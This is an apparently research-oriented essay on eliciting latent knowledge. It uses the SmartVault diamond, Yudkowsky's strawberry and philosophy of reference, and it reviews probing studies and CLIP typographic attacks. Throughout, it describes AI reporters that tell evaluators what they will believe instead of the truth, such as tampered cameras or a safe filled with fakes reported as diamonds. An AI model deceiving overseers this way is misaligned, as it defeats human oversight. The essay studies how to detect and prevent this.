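If labellers press the key that matches their belief 99% of the time, someone who believes the diamond is there presses "yes" with probability 0.99, whether the diamond is on the pedestal or in a thief's pocket. The diamond's location does not screen off the belief from the label in the same way. If we know only that the diamond is gone, we expect the label "no", but if we then learn that the footage fooled the labeller, we expect "yes".

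The human's belief and the diamond both cause the labels, so "find the cause of the labels" is ambiguous. A procedure that works backwards from the labels to find their best predictor reaches the belief before the diamond. It stops there because going further back can't improve its predictions.

An AI might avoid the problem if it had no variable for human beliefs. A predictor that forecasts only what a camera will show doesn't need to model the people watching. But a predictor that has to forecast what guards and thieves will do needs some model of what they think is happening. Even without such a model, a reporter could work out from the footage what a viewer would conclude.

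### A thousand labelled scenes

Suppose developers have 1,000 labelled scenes, and that people made honest mistakes about 20 of them. One hypothesis is that the labels report the diamond variable, and the other is that they report the human-belief variable. Give both hypotheses a fixed noise rate of 1%, so that any label has a probability of 0.01 of disagreeing with the variable it reports. The human-belief variable agrees with all 1,000 labels and the diamond variable with 980:

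P(labels | belief variable) = 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰

P(labels | diamond variable) = 0.99⁹⁸⁰ × 0.01²⁰

The first is larger by a factor of (0.99 / 0.01)²⁰ = 99²⁰, or about 8 × 10³⁹. Even with the noise rate that best fits the diamond hypothesis, 2%, the factor is still about 10³⁸. More data of the same quality would count further against the diamond hypothesis, since 10,000 scenes with 200 mistakes would give a factor of 99²⁰⁰.

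This calculation assumes that the AI can tell which 20 scenes people got wrong. If the mistakes were random lapses of attention, nothing in the scenes would reveal them. The AI's best estimate of what the labeller believed would then match its best estimate of where the diamond was, and the 20 labels would count equally against both hypotheses. But the AI needs to foresee only a few of the mistakes. If it can foresee five of the 20, the factor is 99⁵, about nine and a half billion. Many real mistakes are probably foreseeable, since a bad camera angle or a convincing piece of glass will fool most people in the same way.

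A training method may favour simple functions as well as ones that fit the labels. If each extra bit in a function's description halves its prior probability, a factor of 99²⁰ equals about 133 bits, roughly the information in 17 typed characters. Training could therefore favour the direct translator despite its worse fit, as long as its description were more than 133 bits shorter than the human simulator's. Christiano and colleagues considered a penalty on complexity, which might work because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms. Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The definitions may get longer as the predictor's model grows, but the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the simulator eventually becomes the simpler of the two.

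If people make no mistakes, both variables agree with every label and the likelihoods are equal. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume this case. They think developers might well find ways to remove errors from a training set, and they want a method that selects the direct translator for a reason rather than by luck.

One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool colleagues who are watching, and then labels the scene herself. A reporter that imitates the viewers now gets some answers wrong. But a reporter that reasons in human concepts and checks for every trick a person might think of gets them right. It would still be fooled by tampering that no person could understand. The label now depends on the operator's belief, which is true more often than a viewer's but is still a human belief.

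### Yudkowsky's strawberry

Yudkowsky (2016) described the problem in the Arbital entry *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, five years before the SmartVault, with a strawberry in place of the diamond. In his example, a teacher shows an AI objects classified as strawberries or not, and the AI receives a pattern of pixels from a webcam. By labeling an object a strawberry, the teacher means that a strawberry is among the causes of those pixels. An AI that learned a concept of the pixels themselves might pursue its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of its own webcam.

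Getting the AI to think about the causes of its pixels solves only half of the problem, because the labels have causes too. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky has one person place objects on a pedestal and a second press a button when she sees a strawberry there. They want to point to the strawberry, and the "finger" they point with is the second person's judgement and her hand on the button. If the AI understands this later part of the causal chain, a concept such as her judgement should fit the training data better than the concept of a strawberry, because the strawberry affects the label through her judgement, which also has other causes.

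The causal chain continues past her judgement to the button press. Suppose she slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Neither strawberries nor her beliefs about strawberries explain that label. The concept that fits every label is "whatever gets the button pressed", so a strict search for the best predictor would not select the human-belief variable either. The SmartVault calculation counted such slips in its 1% noise rate, but an AI that could foresee them would predict the labels better by tracking whether the button gets pressed.

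Letting the AI run its own experiments makes this worse. It could put a plastic strawberry on the pedestal to test whether plastic ones count, and if the fake fools the labeller, the labeller will press the button as if they did. Yudkowsky also warns that the problem may appear late. While an AI understands strawberries but not people, "strawberry" may be its best concept for predicting when the button is pressed. It may start to prefer a concept involving the labeller's psychology only after it has become much more capable, when its developers may already trust it.

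The remedy he discusses most is to forbid the learned concept from depending on the labeller. For example, an algorithm might have to relate the object on the pedestal directly to the button, without using the part of its model that represents her. He doubts that this would work in a very capable system. The concept could come to include complicated properties of the object that in effect describe how she would react to it, and these would predict the labels better than "strawberry" does. Still, he doesn't think the problem looks impossible. An algorithm might detect when a concept of an object starts to contain facts about an observer, or its designers might limit how complex the concept can become.

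### Penalising "downstream" variables

Christiano and colleagues turned a similar idea into a training rule. A predictor computes its variables in some order, ending with the forecast video. The direct translator needs the variables about the diamond, which the predictor computes before the video, while the human simulator needs the video itself. The rule therefore lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read, and penalizes it for all the computation used to produce them. It also penalizes the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the earliest variables and redo the rest of the predictor's work without penalty.

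In some scenes the rule works as intended. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and long afterwards the screen rips. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor reaches the rip, because a person who saw the whole video would notice it.

Their counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond, then steals it only if he can do so undetected. Once the predictor has computed the rigging, there is enough information to conclude that people will believe the diamond is safe. Whether it *is* safe depends on later events that the predictor hasn't computed yet. A reporter could output "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will stay or people will believe it has stayed. Such a reporter can stop here, while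 an honest one needs more computation. Training may favour this shortcut if it ever saves computation on the training scenes, where both kinds of argument lead to the same labels.

The causal chain shows what went wrong. The belief is downstream of the diamond only while the camera works. After the thief has rigged it, there are two separate chains:

rigged camera → screen → human belief

rigged camera → chance to steal unseen → diamond

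The diamond no longer influences the belief, and nothing guarantees that the predictor will compute the diamond first. The rule would need to go by the order in which things normally happen, but it goes by the order of computation in this particular scene. (Telling normal causes from abnormal ones is a problem of its own, and the built strawberry will raise it again.)

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for better ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes several variations on this rule. Some entrants proposed penalising the reporter according to how many variables it reads. Others proposed training a second model to reconstruct the video from those variables, and penalising the reporter if the reconstruction succeeds. Both proposals face almost the same counterexample, because a few variables may be enough to establish what people will believe but not what is true.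 Assigning each question a small, fixed set of variables avoids this, but a predictor may not store a given fact in a fixed place. Another entry used the reporter to define causal interventions on the predictor, which changes the test from reading variables to altering them.

None of these counterexamples shows that the penalty would fail on a real system. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible world in which it fails, and they say little about how likely such worlds are. The example of the thief who waits shows that the order of computation can't *define* the difference between a diamond and a belief about a diamond, though it may still be a useful clue.

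### The impossibility theorems

A proof about a whole class of training methods would be more informative than a list of counterexamples, and Friedl and colleagues supplied one in June 2026. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets with two additional kinds of node. A decision node stands for a choice the AI makes, and arrows into it come from whatever the AI can observe when it chooses. A utility node stands for the score that training tries to maximise. To show where the evaluator fits in, they use the example of an AI that judges whether computer code is correct, but the diagram suits the vault just as well:

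diamond → recording → evaluator's verdict → score ← AI's answer

Another arrow runs from the recording to the AI's answer, because the AI sees the recording too. The score is 1 if the answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs directly from the diamond to the score. Friedl and colleagues require this in their definition of a training strategy, which allows the score to depend only on variables that the developers observe.

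By Theorem 5.1, every AI that performs optimally in training is dishonest if the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the AI observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. An optimal AI gives the answer most likely to match the verdict, which in these cases isn't the answer most likely to be true. For almost all environments of a suitable kind, a result by Richens and Everitt implies that such an AI has an accurate model of its surroundings, so it does not believe its own answer.

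In the example of the thousand scenes, it matters whether the evaluator's mistakes are learnable or random. If an evaluator errs at random in 2% of cases, the truth is still the most probable verdict in every scene, so honesty earns the highest expected score. Learnable mistakes remove this guarantee. But the theorem applies only to AIs that perform optimally, and real training usually stops short of that. With 20 learnable mistakes in 1,000 scenes, an honest AI would still get 98% of the available score, and we can't infer from the theorem what a method that stops at 98% will produce.

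Theorem 5.2 is the impossibility result from the start of this account, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Its proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and matching the evaluator's verdict. Both goals require the same behaviour throughout training, so an AI with the second goal scores perfectly. A training method that does not distinguish between perfect scorers may therefore produce such an AI. This is a much more general form of the earlier tie between the two likelihoods.

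The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that training has no bias among functions that fit equally well. Real training methods are biased toward some of these functions, and the penalties on complexity and downstream variables were attempts to bias them toward the right ones. The theorem implies that developers need some such bias, but it doesn't rule out a good one, or methods that examine the inside of a system rather than its answers.

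The theorems assume that every question refers unambiguously to one shared variable, and this assumption matters most for the causal standard. The AI in the proof can't misunderstand "diamond", but it still gives the evaluator's verdict because training rewarded that. So an AI can fail to report on the diamond even when it is clear what the word refers to.

### Quirky language models

Yudkowsky had suggested a toy model in which the labeller sometimes makes systematic mistakes. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built something close to it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They took eight language models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and trained a separate copy of each on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, for a total of 96. Each copy learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when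 it contained "Bob". With "Bob" in the prompt, for example, a model trained on addition accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high.

Mallen and colleagues then looked for the correct answer inside the models with *linear probes*. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the network, with weights chosen so that the sum separates true statements from false ones. In their main tests, they fitted the probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the truth always matches the answer the model is about to give, so the probe could have learned to track either one. Theorem 5.2 relies on this kind of tie, and here the tests on Bob's prompts can show which of the two the probe learned.

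The probes mostly tracked the truth rather than Bob's mistakes. On a scale where 0% matches a probe fitted to Bob's mistakes and 100% matches one fitted to the truth in Alice's prompts, the best method scored 89%. In a harder test, the probes were fitted only on Alice's easiest questions and tried on Bob's hardest ones, to imitate a situation in which people can check only easy cases. The best method then scored 75%.

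Probes on the middle layers generally followed the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output even when it was wrong. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on the kind of data the probes were fitted to. Christiano and colleagues had compared their downstream penalty to a preference for answers from earlier layers, so the experiment gives some support to the idea behind the penalty, even though the waiting thief example shows that the penalty doesn't work as a general rule.

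The experiment is weaker evidence about the SmartVault. The competing variable was the model's own next answer, which is much simpler than a person's belief about a scene. The labels used to fit the probes were also correct, so they didn't favour probes that predict a mistaken labeller's answers, as the 20 wrong labels would. The models had learned the right answers from explicit training on similar questions, whereas nobody can train a system on the right answers about tampering that no person can detect.

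Later work has mostly added evidence that models can represent a truth they don't state. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes generalise reasonably well with limited supervision. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying they knew it, and found that many of their methods for extracting it beat simple baselines.

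*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) came closer to the question of human beliefs. The study had Llama 3.3 70B, a model several times larger than the quirky ones, play people from the past, including Charles Darwin. It examined false claims that those people would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. A truth probe scored the claims on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. After training on a character's answers, the model almost always took on the character's identity, but the probe's score for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. So the model could express another person's beliefs with little change in what it represented as true.

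In the same results, though, the false beliefs scored 0.43 after that training, which implies that they scored about 0.38 before it, well above the average false statement. The probe may be responding partly to how plausible a claim sounds, or how often people have made it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track a property related to truth, such as coherence or the likelihood that a statement appears in text. A claim that many people once believed would score high on both, so a probe that tracks either property would partly track human belief.

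Other kinds of training changed the model more. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The score for falsehoods about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, rose by 0.28. The direction in the network that separates true from false turned considerably, so developers can't assume that a probe fitted before such training will still match that direction afterward.

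### The origin of a word and the cause of a label

A defender of the causal standard can object that the thousand scenes are the wrong place to look for what "diamond" refers to, because the labellers didn't introduce the word. They learned it from other speakers, along a chain that leads back to mined stones, and used it with the reference it already had. When a labeller mistakes a photograph for the real diamond, her belief causes her to press "yes", but the word in the question still refers to the stone. She therefore says something false about the diamond, just as people who credit Peano with Dedekind's axioms say something false about Peano.

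This seems right as an account of what "diamond" names, but it changes what counts as a good translation. On the causal standard, the 20 labels are errors however well some other variable predicts them, and a reporter that agrees with only 980 of the 1,000 labels may be perfect. The factor of 99²⁰ shows which variable the labels report, but on this standard a good translation depends on what "diamond" names.

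It is harder to see how developers could use this in training. They can't reward the reporter for tracking the stone itself, because the score has to depend on something they observe. They can't observe the stone reliably in every scene, which is why they need a reporter.

They could choose their examples with the word's origin in mind. They could place tested stones in the vault and label the scenes from their own records instead of from what appears on a screen. The chain would then run from the stone through a gemmologist's test and a written record to the label. This should remove many mistakes, including most of those that come from convincing images. But even if it removed all the mistakes, the diamond variable would only do as well as a variable for what the records say.

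A more promising use is to collect mistakes on purpose. Developers could stage scenes that fool viewers, record both the viewers' answers and the truth, and look for a variable that predicts the wrong answers. That variable is a good candidate for human belief, and developers could penalise any reporter that relies on it. The causal theory justifies the penalty because it implies that the belief is the wrong referent even where it fits the labels. The penalty would rule out a reporter that imitates the viewers but, like the trusted operator's labels, it wouldn't rule out one that imitates the people who staged the scenes.

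Developers could also put the distinction into words and hope that the system understands it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar approach. It attaches a description of the evaluator to each training example, then describes an ideal evaluator when the system is in use. In one small test, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility, which the prompt stated. When the prompt later described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without descriptions. Three of the nine training runs failed to produce the improvement.

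This is probably the most direct way to tell a system that the labels are imperfect reports about something else. However, whenever agreement earned less than 1 point, correcting the user earned more, so part of the training rewarded the truth and came with a description that identified it. The model only had to continue a pattern it had seen. But when no person can detect the tampering, every available evaluator gives the wrong answer, and the system would have to work out from descriptions alone what an evaluator who could see the diamond would say.

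## Convincing fakes: does a word cover what people mistake for its referent?

Jewellers used to sell colourless zircons from Sri Lanka as "Matara diamonds", and some people wear cubic zirconia thinking it is diamond. These stones have caused people to say "diamond", just as real diamonds have. If a word names whatever causes its use, it is hard to see why "diamond" doesn't name these stones too.

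### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that he was writing about thoughts rather than public words, and about theories on which a thought is about whatever causes it. Suppose that a symbol in someone's mind, "horse", occurs when she sees a horse, and also when she sees a cow across a field on a dark night. We want to say that she mistook the cow for a horse. But if the symbol means whatever causes it, it means *horse or cow on a dark night*, and she made no mistake. Any other error would likewise become a correct use of a symbol with a broader meaning, so nobody could ever be wrong. This is called the *disjunction problem* because logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction.

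Counting only reliable causes doesn't help. Robert Cummins points out in *Covariance II*, a chapter about Fodor, that someone who can't tell shrews from mice will reliably think "mouse" when a shrew runs past. Good fakes also reliably make people think of the real thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* add a case that involves no mistake. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes people think of dogs, but "dog" doesn't mean *dog or question about Fido*.

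An AI's world model could contain two variables, *diamond*, which is true of stones with the tetrahedral carbon lattice, and *diamond or good fake*, which is also true of any stone that would fool the people who handle it. If people have met good fakes, the second variable fits their past use of the word "diamond" better. If they haven't, the two fit equally well. The proof that error-free labels do not single out honest answers relies on the same kind of tie. An AI that used the second variable could fill a safe with fakes and report that it was full of diamonds.

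The rival variable in the guarded vault example was about people's beliefs, but *diamond or good fake* is about stones, so a penalty on modeling people's beliefs might not affect it.

The same problem arises on the AI's side of the translation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that an internal state may correlate with an object, the light it reflects, background conditions and whatever triggers the state by mistake. Correlation doesn't determine which of these the state represents. They also cite a proof that larger models have more chance correlations between their internal activity and any given property. Step 3 of the causal standard may get harder as models grow, because more variables will look like a match.

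### The learning period

In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed that a symbol gets its meaning only from what triggers it while someone is learning it. For example, a teacher trains a learner on real dogs in good light and makes sure she can tell them from foxes and stuffed dogs. Once the symbol has acquired the function of responding to dogs, if a fox triggers it, the learner has made an error.

For a world model, this suggests choosing the variable that fits the occasions on which people learned the word from verified examples, and ignoring all other occasions. The data would then exclude every buyer whom a jeweller later fooled.

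Fodor objected that if a fox appearing just before the training ended would have triggered the symbol, the learner had apparently learned *dog or fox*, even though this never showed during her lessons. Likewise, an apprentice who has handled only real diamonds might have called a good zircon a diamond at any point in the training. It is also unclear when learning stops. Cummins adds that people seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it, so there may be no learning period of the kind Dretske needs.

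Fodor rejects the reply that the teacher meant dogs and would have corrected the learner, because it relies on the teacher's intentions, and theories of this sort are supposed to explain how thoughts come to be about anything. Developers don't have to follow that rule, so they can use the teacher's intentions if they can find them out. But if the fake would have fooled the teacher too, her corrections fit the meaning *diamond or good fake*, and asking what she meant by "diamond" raises the original translation problem again.

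Dretske revised his account in 1986, using the example of bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide them down toward magnetic north, away from surface water, whose oxygen would kill them. The magnets might indicate oxygen-free water or just the direction of the magnetic field. A more complex organism might also sense temperature and have an internal state that either sense can trigger. That state doesn't track the field or the temperature alone, so oxygen-free water is a better candidate for what it represents. If the organism can also learn new cues, the state has no fixed list of cues to track.

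People's ways of recognising diamonds have changed too. Many jewellers now use a probe that measures how well a stone conducts heat. Cubic zirconia fails this test, but moissanite, a form of silicon carbide, often passes. A developer could follow the word "diamond" through such changes and look for the variable that stays relevant. This would rule out meanings that include a fixed list of fakes, but not *diamond or whatever passes the current test*. Cummins finds the same gap in Dretske's revision. The revision gives a reason to prefer a distant cause to the cues that signal it, but if mice and shrews both trigger a symbol, it doesn't determine which of them the symbol means.

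### Ideal conditions

Fodor briefly favoured another answer, that a symbol means whatever would cause it under ideal conditions. A causal world model lets the developer test this directly by *intervention*, which means setting a variable to a chosen value and recomputing everything that depends on it. The developer sets the light to good and gives the viewer a full laboratory, then computes whether she would still call the stone a diamond. She would if it were a real diamond, but not if it were a zircon.

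But the choice of a laboratory already assumes a good deal about what "diamond" means. X-ray equipment is ideal for identifying a crystal structure. If "diamond" meant any clear hard stone, daylight and a scratch test would be enough, and cubic zirconia would pass. Putnam makes a similar point in the lecture *A Theory of Reference* with an invented word, "superbillionaire", for someone with at least a hundred billion dollars. Suppose the few people this rich hide their wealth and never use the word. They may never cause anyone else to use it either, yet it still refers to them. We could say that people *would* apply the word to them if they knew the relevant facts, but we can't tell which facts are relevant unless we know what the word means.

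Specifying the conditions would still leave more than one possible meaning. If only dogs trigger a symbol in good light, the symbol could mean *dog* or *dog in good light*. It could also mean a dog's image on the retina, which is among the causes however good the light is.

Developers could let speakers decide which conditions matter. Putnam's Archimedes would have begun to doubt that his strange metal was gold once he saw it separate into two substances. Similarly, developers could use a world model to predict whether people would stop calling a stone a diamond after learning everything the model contains about it. This *retraction test* needs no prior definition of "diamond" and is probably the most usable test in this section. Its weakness is that it relies on predicting human beliefs, though under better conditions than usual. People's reactions may also depend on how they learn the facts.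 A customer who hears the same truths about a laboratory-grown diamond from a chemist and from a dealer in mined stones could give each a different answer about whether it is a diamond.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and later refined, starts from the idea that fakes trigger the word only because real diamonds do. If diamonds didn't prompt people to say "diamond", zircons wouldn't either. But people could learn to recognise zircons and go on calling diamonds by their name. More exactly, a symbol "X" means X if:

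1. It is a law that Xs cause "X".
2. If anything else causes "X", its power to do so depends on Xs causing "X", and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time. It isn't a matter of how the connections arose.

The laws here are like those of geology, and hold only other things being equal.

Cummins tests the third condition with a story about Broomhilda, a girl whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she has never seen one and practises on shrews. Shrews trigger her symbol only because the tribe wants mice, and mice could trigger it only because she trained on shrews. Each connection therefore depends historically on the other, yet the symbol means *mouse*. Fodor replies that only her present dispositions count, which Cummins finds rather ad hoc. The causal theory of reference deals with the public word "mouse" more easily, because Broomhilda learned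 it from her elders and the chain of speakers leads back to mice.

To test a world model for asymmetric dependence, a developer would break one connection at a time and see whether the other survives. Cummins shows that the result depends on how one breaks it. With diamonds in place of mice, and supposing that people go by sparkle, these are three of the ways:

| Intervention | Do diamonds still prompt "diamond"? | Do zircons? |
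|---|---|---|
| Sparkle no longer prompts the word | no | no |
| People learn to recognise zircons | yes | no |
| A coating dulls every diamond | no | yes |

Fodor needs the zircon connection to fail when the diamond connection fails. This happens if we remove the effect of sparkle, but not if we dull the diamonds. He also needs the diamond connection to survive when the zircon connection fails. This happens if people learn to recognise zircons, but not if we remove the effect of sparkle. So the developer has to use a different kind of intervention for each connection. Cummins admits he has no decisive argument against stipulating this, but he doubts that such a carefully adjusted rule explains why the symbol means what it does.

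Putnam has a similar objection. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier". Putnam thinks that if they never did, the word would almost certainly refer to something else. In that case real soldiers wouldn't prompt it either, so the dependence would be mutual. Fodor could ask us to imagine people who always see through the pretence. Putnam answers that a world with such people is extremely far from ours, and that their knowledge would already presuppose the ability to refer.

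Putnam also objects that no ordinary speaker would know how to assess a claim about what would happen if cats didn't cause people to say "cat". A world model helps here because it gives a definite result for each specified intervention. But someone still has to choose the interventions, and that takes much the same judgement as deciding that "diamond" doesn't cover zircons.

The test is also least reliable for the most convincing fakes. Suppose nobody can tell jadeite from nephrite. Anything that stops one from triggering "jade" will then stop the other, so neither connection is more basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on Fodor's conditions, the symbol then can't mean jadeite, nephrite or even jade. A perfect fake diamond would produce the same result for "diamond", even if the AI had separate variables for real and fake diamonds.

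Sparkle itself is another candidate for what "diamond" means. If people recognised diamonds only by their sparkle, the word's connection to diamonds would depend on its connection to sparkle, but not the reverse, and "diamond" would mean sparkle. People actually recognise diamonds in many ways, so the word's connection to any one appearance isn't basic. But its connection to diamonds isn't basic either, because each appearance could still prompt the word without that connection.

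Critics also ask why zircons' causing the symbol should depend in this way on diamonds' causing it, unless the symbol already means *diamond*. This is a serious objection to Fodor, who wanted to explain meaning without presupposing it. It matters less for translation, where a reliable sign of what a word means would be enough.

### Image models that read

Interventions of this kind are possible on real networks. CLIP, a vision system that OpenAI announced in 2021, learned from pairs of images and text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes individual units in CLIP that responded to several forms of one idea. According to OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, an article announcing the work, one unit responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and the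 string "$$$", and by activating it the researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Even handwritten text in a photograph could often make CLIP misclassify the image.

OpenAI regards these units as a form of abstraction and compares them to a neuron in the human brain that responds to photographs, sketches and the written name of the actress Halle Berry. On that view, the word "spider" activates the unit without error, much as the question about Fido makes people think of dogs. But if CLIP uses the unit to decide what is in a picture, the written word works as a fake spider. This case supports Landau and Keren, who draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea and recommend looking at both what causes a state and what the rest of the system does with it.

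*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found similar units in models that had originally learned only from text, and showed that adjusting them could remove concepts from image captions. Later work found that CLIP handles objects and written words partly in different places. In *Dyslexify* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues pasted the name of one object onto pictures of another and fitted linear probes to every layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. They traced the word information to a small set of *attention heads*, the components that move information between parts of the image. Switching off at most about a tenth of the heads improved accuracy on the doctored pictures by up to 22.06% and reduced it by less than 1% on ordinary ones.

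Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found that many heads deal overwhelmingly with either objects or text, but left some unclassified. Turning the text heads' attention away from the image improved accuracy by up to 46.9%, again with a trade-off of about 1% or less. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports gains from a related method, including for larger models that answer questions about pictures.

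These interventions show that CLIP can recognise objects without its text-reading heads. Testing for asymmetric dependence would also require disabling object recognition and checking whether written words still affected the classification. If they did, neither route would depend on the other, and by Fodor's conditions a unit that both routes activate would not mean just *spider*.

A developer who finds a unit that fits a word has reason to keep looking, because another part of the network may distinguish the object from its imitations. The evidence is indirect, since the 2021 units came from a version of CLIP with a different architecture from those in the later studies. It is also much easier to tell a written word from a spider than a good zircon from a diamond.

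### Fakes among the founding samples

The causal standard relies on a word's founding samples, and some of those may be fakes. Suppose people introduced the word "diamond" using 100 similar-looking stones, 90 of them diamonds and 10 zircons. On Putnam's account, the word refers to things with the nature that most of the samples share, so it never applied to the 10 zircons, just as "gold" never applied to the pyrites among the gold. (This assumes that the relevant nature is the crystal structure. Justifying that choice over something else the 90 stones share is the qua problem.) The standard therefore selects the variable *diamond*, even though it fits only 90 of the stones and *diamond or zircon* fits all 100.

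Putnam's treatment of jade suggests that if 50 were diamonds and 50 were zircons, there would be two kinds of "diamond", and the matching variable would be *diamond or zircon*. The word would cover zircons only because there were more of them at the start. Putnam gives no percentage at which the answer changes, and any exact figure would be arbitrary. At 70–30, the standard may give no definite answer.

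Simple counting is unworkable because later direct uses keep adding to the founding samples. In the example, those samples were 90 diamonds and 10 zircons. If people pointed at a stone and called it a diamond on 1,000 later occasions, and 900 of those stones were cubic zirconia, diamonds would make up only 190 of the 1,100 samples, or 17%. By majority, "diamond" would then name cubic zirconia, so successful fraud would have changed the word's meaning.

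According to Robert Rupert's *best test theory*, a causal theory of what mental symbols for natural kinds mean, a symbol means the kind that triggers it in the highest proportion of encounters. If one kind triggers it on four of six encounters and another on three of three, it means the second kind, even though the first has triggered it more times. This would keep a symbol from meaning a fake just because the fake is common. But a fake can also trigger the symbol at a higher rate, because some real diamonds are uncut and can look like dull pebbles. If people thought "diamond" on seeing 60 of every 100 diamonds and 80 of every 100 cut zircons, the symbol would mean *zircon*. This example might not count against Rupert's theory, which applies only when people have no intentions about what the symbol should cover, because buyers of diamonds usually have such intentions.

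Those intentions suggest a better rule: a stone counts as a sample only if people would still call it a diamond after learning what it is. Laboratory-grown diamonds joined the samples when people began to call them diamonds, and many people go on doing so after they learn how the stones were made. Someone who discovers that her ring holds cubic zirconia, however, will usually say that it wasn't a diamond after all. The rule therefore excludes the 900 fakes, and it also excludes the 10 original zircons if people would stop calling them diamonds on learning what they were.

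This is the retraction test again, so it relies on human judgement, and it might not settle the case of 50 diamonds and 50 zircons. If people learned that the stones were two different minerals, they might keep the word "diamond" for both, as they did with "jade", or reserve it for the harder one. Until they decide, an AI can tell them which mineral a stone is, but there may be no correct answer to whether it is a diamond.

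## A strawberry made from scratch: telling normal causes from abnormal ones

Suppose someone asks an AI to put a strawberry on a plate, and the AI assembles one from atoms instead of fetching one. Christiano and colleagues would ask the reporter why the object looks like a strawberry. They don't expect it to settle whether the object really is one, because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count. Normally, a strawberry looks like one because it grew on a strawberry plant. If the AI built it by methods that people have no words for, the reporter could answer that something beyond human understanding had happened, and that would be enough to distinguish it from a strawberry that grew on a plant.

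The AI might also have built the plant, with the right DNA. So the questioner asks why the plant is the way it is, and the normal reason is that it grew from the seed of an earlier plant. For an ordinary strawberry, these questions eventually lead back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange and that nobody doubts was a strawberry plant.

Christiano and colleagues care about strawberries mainly as practice for a question about people. If a predicted future appears to show people living safe and happy lives, the researchers want to know what caused that appearance. In the normal history, the AI kept people safe and working cameras recorded it. In abnormal histories, the camera faces a moving picture, or actors pretend to be happy, or tiny computers control some of the people's neurons. All of these histories could produce the same footage. But a moving picture could have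 shown almost anything, and like the other abnormal causes, it would produce this footage only because someone worked to make it look right.

Their example of a replaced chair shows why they ask about causes. Suppose someone asks an AI that models the world as constantly changing fields, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" The AI should answer yes, even if its world model contains no lasting object that corresponds to the chair. But if somebody had swapped the chair at 7:05 for one chosen to look identical, it would be plainly wrong to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That answer would also be wrong if somebody had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06, although it might then be unclear whether it was still the same chair.

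On this account, a hidden cause doesn't always make the usual explanation wrong. If Bob picks 7 as a random number because of a tiny machine in his brain, "randomness" would still be an acceptable explanation, since people have no better one for the ordinary case. But if the machine makes him answer "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, it is wrong to explain that he learned it at school. A cause is "normal" here if it matches the causal story people already have in mind, and the reporter needs some way to find that story in the AI's world model.

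### Seeing, naming and deviant causal chains

A *deviant causal chain* produces the usual effect by an abnormal route. In a 1980 paper on veridical hallucination, the philosopher David Lewis described a wizard who casts a spell that makes the man in front of him hallucinate at random. By chance, the man hallucinates exactly what is before his eyes, a wizard casting a spell. He doesn't see the wizard, even though the scene caused an experience that matches it, so seeing must require something more.

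Lewis asked what the man would have experienced if the scene had been different. In ordinary sight, a wide range of scenes would have produced correspondingly different experiences, but under the spell they would not. Someone with an artificial eye can pass this test, so Lewis counted that person as seeing, however unusual the mechanism.

The same test works on the camera in the vault. If the camera is working, the picture would have changed had someone taken the diamond, but if a thief has put a screen in front of it, the picture would have stayed the same. The test needs no notion of a normal mechanism, so a new type of camera could pass it. However, to run the test on an AI's world model, a developer has to change whether the diamond is there and recompute the picture, which requires already knowing which variable represents the diamond. Finding that variable is the task of someone translating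 "diamond", whereas Lewis could take the scene before the man's eyes as given.

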